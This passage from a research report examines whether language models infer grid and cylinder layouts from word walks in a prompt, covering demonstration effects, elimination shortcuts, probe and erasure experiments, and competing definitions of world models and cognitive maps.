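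The walks have only 48 to 80 words. A 64-word walk crosses each link an average of 2.6 times on a 4×4 grid and 1.6 times on a 5×5 grid, counting both directions (own calculation). Some links are therefore missing from the walks, so even a perfect reader couldn't always be sure of the layout.

The researchers tested base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 300 questions for each of five shapes: grids of 4×4, 5×5 and 3×5 words, a 4×4 triangular grid and a 4×4 torus. Demonstrations raised accuracy for every model and shape, and the gains levelled off as more demonstrations were added. Demonstrations taken only from other shapes also helped. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B gave similar results.

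The experiment excluded lines because a model could find the answer by copying the word two positions away in the walk. For the same reason, it excluded any question whose answer appeared exactly two positions from the input.

The torus allows a different shortcut. Two steps right on a 4×4 torus lead to the same word as two steps left, so every solved pair also holds in reverse. If the pairs were chosen at random, the prompt would already contain the answer to 40% of the questions as a reversed pair (own calculation).

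### How much of the gain comes from elimination

Demonstrations can also teach a model to rule out words. For example, in the sample prompt printed by Matsutani and colleagues, a reader can reconstruct the grid in the final question from the walk and the six solved pairs. The sixteenth word never appears in that walk.

```
peach    citrus   apple      strawberry
lemon    lime     cherry     fig
pear     berry    cucumber   banana
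prune    plum     tomato     (unseen)
```

The pairs include "lemon" to "cherry" and "lime" to "fig", and the model must say where "pear" leads. Twelve words already appear in the pairs, and the only other words from the walk, besides "pear", are "plum" and "cucumber". A model can therefore narrow the answer to those two without knowing where any word lies.

Choosing between "cucumber" and "plum" requires the links. The walk never steps between "pear" and "berry", so the answer isn't two known links away. But "pear" is next to "lemon", and the solved pair matches "lemon" with "cherry", so the answer should be next to "cherry". That rules out "plum" and leaves "cucumber". Even this reasoning uses only two links and one solved pair, not the whole grid.

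To measure how much elimination contributes, the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which removes the links but leaves the same words to rule out. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their improvement comes from something other than the graph. Accuracy fell further when the demonstrations kept only the solved pairs, had random answers, or contained only the walks. The models evidently learn from complete, correct demonstrations, but they may mostly be learning how to eliminate words.

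Matsutani and colleagues then looked only at the answers that fell among the three words left after elimination on the 4×4 and triangular grids. A random choice among these would be right a third of the time. With demonstrations, the models chose one of the three more often, and when they did, they were right more than a third of the time. This accuracy improved modestly for Llama 3.2 3B and more for stronger models. The researchers conclude that elimination explains much of the gain but not all of it.

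Three newer closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, provide stronger evidence. The researchers told them to reply with one word from a list of allowed answers, limited the reply to 16 tokens and set reasoning to "none", or to "low" for Gemini. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the final walk clearly lowered these models' accuracy, so they use the links, though perhaps through local reasoning like the step from "lemon" to "cherry".

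These results don't show whether newer reasoning models would still collapse on grids, as the 2025 models did. The closed models were tested on short walks with little or no reasoning, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were tested on long walks with full reasoning and no demonstrations. Testing the newer models under the earlier conditions would make the two sets of results comparable.

### The same arrangement in different directions

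The improvement doesn't come from a clearer arrangement of the activations. Matsutani and colleagues trained the distance-based probe separately for each number of demonstrations, always on activations from the final walk. For Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, the probe's AUROC at layer 20 was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The normalised energy also stayed about the same.

Adding demonstrations changes which directions hold the arrangement. Suppose four words form a square in the first two coordinates of the activations, and adding demonstrations moves the square into the third and fourth. The distances between words stay the same, so the energy does too. A newly trained probe reads the third and fourth coordinates and works as well as before. But a probe trained without demonstrations fails, because it still reads the first two coordinates, where all four words now lie at a single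 point.

In Qwen3-4B, the arrangement moves only partway. The overlap in the table is 1 if two probes read the same plane and 0 if their planes are at right angles.

| Layer | Overlap, 0 and 16 demonstrations | Overlap, 16 and 32 demonstrations | AUROC with 16 demonstrations, own probe | AUROC with 16 demonstrations, probe trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
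| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The planes differ most in late layers, and most of the change happens before the sixteenth demonstration. The old probe's accuracy drops somewhat but remains well above chance.

As demonstrations are added, the average activation of all the words also shifts, almost perpendicular to the probe's plane. That alone means little, because a random direction in 2,560 dimensions makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane (own calculation). A shift shared by all words also leaves the distances between them unchanged. Matsutani and colleagues therefore also base their interpretation on the overlap and the old probe's loss of accuracy.

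They propose that demonstrations move the arrangement to where later parts of the model can read it more easily. The plane does shift when accuracy improves, but the longer prompt alone could cause that shift. One could test this by measuring the shift for demonstrations with random answers, which improve accuracy much less. If the plane moved just as far, the shift would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

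### Erasing the graph directions

A more direct test is to remove the arrangement and see how much the prediction suffers. Matsutani and colleagues did this at every layer, on the words of the final walk:

1. Train a probe and find the plane it reads (or the four-dimensional space, for a torus).
2. Move every word to the average position within that plane, so that the plane no longer distinguishes the words. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged.
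3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat, for 20 rounds in all, because the first plane doesn't contain all the information about the graph.
4. As a control, change the same number of random directions at right angles to the probe's plane, moving each word by the same distance as in step 2.

Matching the distances makes this a stricter control than jackransome's, which removed three random directions. The table below averages the published results over the five shapes (own calculation). Each value is the drop in the log probability of the correct answer, and a drop of 0.10 cuts the probability by about a tenth.

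| Model | Graph directions, 0 demonstrations | Graph directions, 16 demonstrations | Random directions, 0 demonstrations | Random directions, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.176 | 0.062 |

The researchers subtract the random effect from the graph effect and test whether the difference grows with demonstrations. It grew in all 15 combinations of model and shape, with statistical significance in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model use the graph more, though still only partially.

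With demonstrations, the gap between the harm from erasing the graph directions and the harm from random changes grows mainly because the random changes do much less harm. On average, erasing the graph directions does about as much harm with demonstrations as without them. The exception is Qwen3-14B, where erasing them harmed predictions more with demonstrations on every shape. The results for the two smaller models fit a different explanation, that demonstrations make the model rely more on elimination. Disturbing the walk would then matter less overall, and a larger share of the remaining harm would come from the graph directions.

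The control may also be harsher than the graph erasure, even though it moves words the same distance. Words probably differ less along random directions than along the probe's, so moving them that far pushes them past the average, where the graph erasure stops. This could be why, without demonstrations, the random changes did more harm than the graph erasure in 14 of the 15 combinations.

However, the test may understate how much the models use the graph, because the erasure is incomplete. With 16 demonstrations, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still had an AUROC of 0.68 on the 4×4 grid after 20 rounds of erasure, down from 0.76.

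The words in the solved pairs, where Lepori and colleagues found a weaker arrangement, provide better evidence that information from the walk reaches the new task. As Matsutani and colleagues added demonstrations, the normalised energy of these words fell, while that of the words in the walk hardly changed. A probe trained on the walk also became better at reading links from the pairs. At the point where the model answers, attention in the middle and late layers shifted from the pairs towards the walk.

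Previous-token heads can't explain this change, because the text just before each word in the pairs is the same no matter how many demonstrations come first. The model must be retrieving information about each word from its earlier appearances in the walk. That information could be the word's position on the grid or only a list of its neighbours, since the list would be enough to get from "pear" to "cucumber".

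## What counts as a world model

Whether a list of each word's neighbours counts as a world model depends on the definition, and researchers use several. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that "world model" has no precise definition. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) points out that people apply the term to a video generator, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine.

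The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that people build small-scale models of reality in their minds and use them to anticipate events. Current definitions differ mainly in how closely the model must resemble the world and how much the system must use it.

### Structure that a simple probe can read

The least demanding definition requires only resemblance, which means that a simple function can recover the structure from the activations. In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explains that the function has to be simple because a deep network used as a probe might work out the state of the world from the text itself. A linear probe can do little more than translate the activations, so if it succeeds, they must already contain the state.

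One of his examples uses instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the exact state of about 75% of the beakers from a language model's activations. Assuming that no beaker ever changes would get 63% right, so probe accuracy means little without a baseline.

A listener asked Andreas how he could tell a state from something that merely occurs alongside it. He answered that one can test whether the representation controls the text the model produces. He also conceded that these world models may be little more than the latest statements about each object, stored with that object. In graph tracing, neighbour mixing would similarly store traces of the preceding words with each word.

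With so few words, even a linear function can be too flexible. If the sixteen average activations point in independent directions, as they easily can in 4,096 dimensions, a linear function can map them to any arrangement, including a scrambled grid. The evidence for grids mostly avoids this problem. PCA doesn't use any information about the graph, and Matsutani and colleagues tested their probe on 300 prompts they had not used to train it.

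### Structure that the output depends on

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this idea into a formal definition and add conditions that exclude trivial cases. They divide a network into two stages. The first turns an input into activations, z = f₁(x), and the second turns the activations into an output, y = f₂(z). The input comes from observing the world, so x = α(w). The activations contain a world model if a simple function g recovers a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

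g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In graph tracing, w is the grid with its words and the walk, α lists the words that the walk visits, φ gives the words' positions, and g is the probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg then use three further terms:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover it from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output.

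The arrangement of a grid counts as learned, but the model doesn't have to learn much. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that a table of which words occur together can already contain a rough linear model of the world, and the table of transitions in a long grid walk does contain one. The grid can be drawn so that each word's horizontal position is 1.28 times the average of its neighbours' positions, which puts "apple" at −1.00, "bird" at −0.45 and "house" at −1.12 (own calculation). A linear function of the table is therefore enough to calculate the positions. The prompt is only a list of words, and a linear function of a list can't count which word follows which, so the model must do that counting but needn't do more.

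The grid may not count as emergent, because the correct output also contains it. After "apple", the correct output gives "bird" and "house" a probability of 0.5 each. Averaging the positions of those two words with these weights and multiplying by 1.28 again gives the position of "apple". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider such cases uninteresting because the representation is "almost forced by the task".

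However, whether the grid is emergent depends on which functions one allows. The answer changes if a single probe has to work for every placement of the words, as Matsutani and colleagues' probe does. A fixed probe that linked words with similar outputs would fail, because the correct outputs for adjacent words don't overlap.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the causal condition with a neuron in a network trained to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. Fixing the neuron's value made the network write positive or negative reviews, depending on the value. The neuron doesn't determine each character, so it is causal without being "causally complete". The steering experiments on the grid and cylinder give similar partial evidence, although the steering may have worked by changing the identity of the current word rather than its position.

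Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also recommend testing activations that no real input produces, so steering to an empty spot on the grid is a particularly good test. They add that a transformer may read and write a world model at several layers, so a change at one layer can have too little effect. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which work only in some situations. A grid learned from a prompt would be an extreme case, because it exists only within that prompt.

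Researchers had a similar dispute over the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves and found that a probe could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, which is evidence that the network used it. Later studies found that the network also relied on brittle heuristics, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues then compared two Othello models that performed similarly on tests of legal moves and board probes. When different openings led to the same board, the model trained on synthetic games usually treated them alike, but the model trained on championship games usually didn't.

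### Answering questions beyond the next word

Another way to define a world model is by the questions it can be used to answer. In a 2024 essay, Andreas proposed a scale from a look-up table to a simulator. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this scale with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. This report adds the equivalent grid questions in the last column for comparison.

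| Type of model | What it can answer about the solar system | Equivalent question about the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A fixed set of stored questions | Which words have followed "apple"? |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | How many steps separate "apple" and "math"? |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where will the planets be tomorrow? | Where might the walk be in ten steps? |
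| Simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | How would that change if the link between "car" and "box" disappeared? |

On this scale, Mitchell places word representations built from co-occurrence near the map. The in-context grid belongs there too, unless it is no more than a look-up table. She also reports Andreas's point that one should specify how much work a model's user has to do.

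That matters for the grid because a complete table of transitions contains the same facts as a map. Finding the distance from "apple" to "math" in the table means searching outwards from "apple" through six rounds of neighbours. With coordinates, it means adding the three rows between them to the three columns. In a language model, later layers have to do this work in a limited number of steps.

Lepori and colleagues reserve the term "in-context world model" for a representation that a model can build from the prompt and use flexibly for new tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly writes in *muddles about models* that models with no downstream use are "scarcely worthy of the name". A representation of the grid that guided only the next step of the walk would count as causal for Li, Viégas and Wattenberg but would not meet this stricter requirement.

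Matsutani and colleagues adopt parts of both views. They say a model contains a world model if its activations encode a relevant property of the world and its predictions depend on that encoding. They define "in-context world modeling" as inferring a world from the prompt and performing a different task in it.

### Coherence across different sequences

Vafa and colleagues judge a model only by its behaviour. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered such a world if, after every valid sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows continuations that are valid from only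 one of those states after the sequence that leads there, and rejects them after the other.

Suppose a model reads directions instead of words on the 4×4 grid, always starting at "apple". Both "east, south" and "south, east" lead to "car", so the compression test requires the model to allow the same continuations after both. The sequence "east, south, east" leads to "box". Any one move is legal from both "car" and "box", so checking only the next move can't distinguish them. But "east, east" is legal from "car" and runs off the grid from "box". To pass the distinction test, the model must allow that continuation from "car" and reject it from "box".

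A model that knows nothing about the board can still pass a test that checks only whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

Their main experiment trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi routes. A model trained on random routes almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe recovered its current intersection 99% of the time. Yet it passed the compression test for only half of the states. The model therefore met the probing definition of a world model even though its behaviour was inconsistent.

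Incoherence made a model trained on shortest routes bad at handling detours. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid, but only 69% were when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal turn. At the average length of its training routes, about a third of routes would include a detour, so most routes with a detour failed (own calculation). Vafa and colleagues changed turns and left the streets open, although Quanta Magazine describes the test as blocking 1% of the streets. The model trained on random routes handled detours much better, even though it had failed half of the compression tests.

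They also tested language models on seating puzzles, in which the state comes from the prompt, as it does in graph tracing. If two sets of statements leave the same seating plans possible, they should allow the same further statements. The compression score tests whether a model recognizes this. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for compression. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

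Coherence is much easier in ordinary graph tracing because the last word identifies the walk's position. Once the model has seen every link, a table of transitions gives the right continuations after any walk that ends in "car". No two words on the 4×4 grid have the same set of neighbours, so the possible next words are also enough to tell any two positions apart. The copying rule could therefore pass both tests without a map.

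A prompt that gave only directions would not solve this problem on the cylinder. A move around the cylinder never reaches an edge, so a model could predict every legal move on the 9×9 cylinder by tracking only which of the nine rings it was on. A prompt that gave both directions and words would be harder, because the model would have to recognise when a loop had returned to an earlier word.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that perfect behaviour is not enough for a system to count as having a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and they think it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. They care how a system works because that affects whether it will succeed outside the test. Vafa and colleagues' approach has the advantage of not requiring access to a model's activations.

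### Cognitive maps in people

Neuroscientists use "cognitive map" for a representation of how places or things relate to one another. Such a map could help an animal find a new route or avoid an obstacle. In rats, some brain cells fire when the animal is at a particular location. In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) asked whether people form a similar map of objects that have no spatial layout.

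Their experiment resembles graph tracing. They placed twelve pictures of objects on a hidden graph and showed 23 people a sequence of 1,596 pictures that followed a random walk on it. The participants only had to press a button to indicate which way round each object was. Afterwards, none reported noticing a structure.

The next day, Garvert and colleagues scanned the participants' brains while showing seven of the objects in random order. They used the fact that a brain region responds less strongly to an object if it has just responded to a similar one. In the entorhinal cortex, the response grew with the number of links on the graph between an object and the one shown before it. A two-dimensional drawing of the objects based on these responses recovered the graph, with a correlation of 0.65 between distances in the drawing and distances on the graph.

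The representation was not a simple flat map. The responses followed a measure called communicability, which adds up all the routes between two objects and gives less weight to longer ones. If A is the adjacency matrix, communicability is

e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where each entry of Aⁿ counts the routes with n links. In a separate group of 26 people, response times also followed communicability, while straight-line distance and the number of links did not explain them.

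Communicability favours the same smooth patterns as neighbour mixing. On a ring of ten words, it multiplies the pattern that rises and falls once around the ring by 5.04 and the pattern that alternates from word to word by 0.14 (own calculation). A similar arrangement in brains and language models therefore doesn't show that either has calculated coordinates.

The human experiment has one clear advantage over most measurements in language models. The pictures appeared in random order on the second day, so mixing each object with the one just before it couldn't have produced the graph, and the participants must have retained something about the relationships. Researchers could test a language model the same way by following the walk with its words in random order, then measuring the activations only in that second part. The closest existing evidence is the weaker arrangement in the solved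 examples of the two-step task.

Garvert and colleagues also found that a distance that ignored direction fitted the responses better than one based on how often each person had seen each transition in each direction. Dirichlet energy treats every link as symmetric, so it can't test this in a language model. Such a test would require a walk that crosses some links much more often in one direction than in the other.

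The participants never had to plan a route or infer a new relationship. The experiment shows a lasting, map-like code that slightly affects response times, but not all the abilities that neuroscientists associate with a cognitive map.

### Actions, goals and change

In reinforcement learning, a world model has to predict what an action will do. Mitchell explains that it uses the current state and the agent's action to compute a representation from which one can predict the next state. World Labs also starts from the standard picture of an agent interacting with a world.

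The grid and cylinder tasks lack most of this. The language model doesn't choose where the walk goes, and the walk has no goal. Only the walk's position changes, while the links stay the same. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave actions out of their definition, so it can apply to a static graph. Even a complete map of the grid would be a world model only in this narrower sense.

Baumgartner and colleagues' walks with compass directions include actions, and their shortest-path task adds a goal. Researchers could add change by removing a link halfway through a prompt and asking for a new route. This would test whether a model can update its representation, but one round of the task would not show whether the model had only adjusted a list of links.

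### How the grid and cylinder results fit the definitions

The table applies each definition to language models that learned the graph from a prompt. It excludes results from transformers trained specifically on grids.

| Definition | What it demands | Is it met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable structure (Andreas's probing argument) | A simple function recovers the graph from the activations | Yes on grids, and probably on the cylinder | PCA plots and probes on grids; distances between activations on the cylinder |
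| Causal structure (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg) | The output depends on the structure, which is not a trivial result of the input or output | Partly on both | Steering changes the predictions, but word identity may explain this; correct outputs may already contain the graph |
| Flexible use (Lepori and colleagues) | The model can use the graph for a new task | Mostly not on grids without demonstrations, partly with them; untested on the cylinder | Performance on the two-step task |
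| Coherent behaviour (Vafa and colleagues) | Sequences that lead to the same state have the same valid continuations | Approximately on both for the next word; the harder version is untested | High accuracy after long walks, which copying could also produce |
| Cognitive map (Garvert and colleagues) | Related items have similar representations, even outside the original sequence | Yes during grid walks, weakly afterwards; untested afterwards on the cylinder | Distance correlations; the arrangement in solved examples |
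| Model of actions (reinforcement learning) | The model predicts the results of chosen actions | Untested | The walks contain no actions |

### Telling a table of transitions from a map

After a long walk, a table of transitions and a map predict the same next words. The two-step task makes the table harder to use but doesn't rule it out. On a flat grid, words two steps apart in a straight line are joined by one two-step route, while diagonal neighbours are joined by two. Counting these routes from "bird" leaves only "sand" and "rock" as possible answers to a two-step rule, and a solved pair can decide between them, as in the "pear" example.

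The tests with reversed links, closed loops and empty spots on the grid, from earlier sections, would separate the two more clearly.

Vafa and colleagues' idea of compression suggests another test. Researchers could give a model two short walks on the same grid that end in the same word. Each walk would reveal enough links to determine the layout, but the two would omit different links leading from that word. A model with a map should make the same predictions after both walks, whereas one that relies on a table should assign higher probability to the links that appeared in the walk it was given. None of the graph tracing experiments discussed so far made this comparison.

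Questions about distance could also distinguish a table from coordinates, because searching a table takes longer as the distance grows, while comparing coordinates does not. If a model had to answer without written reasoning, a sharp fall in accuracy with distance would suggest a search. Steady accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the successor representation also contains information about distant words and could give approximate distances without coordinates.
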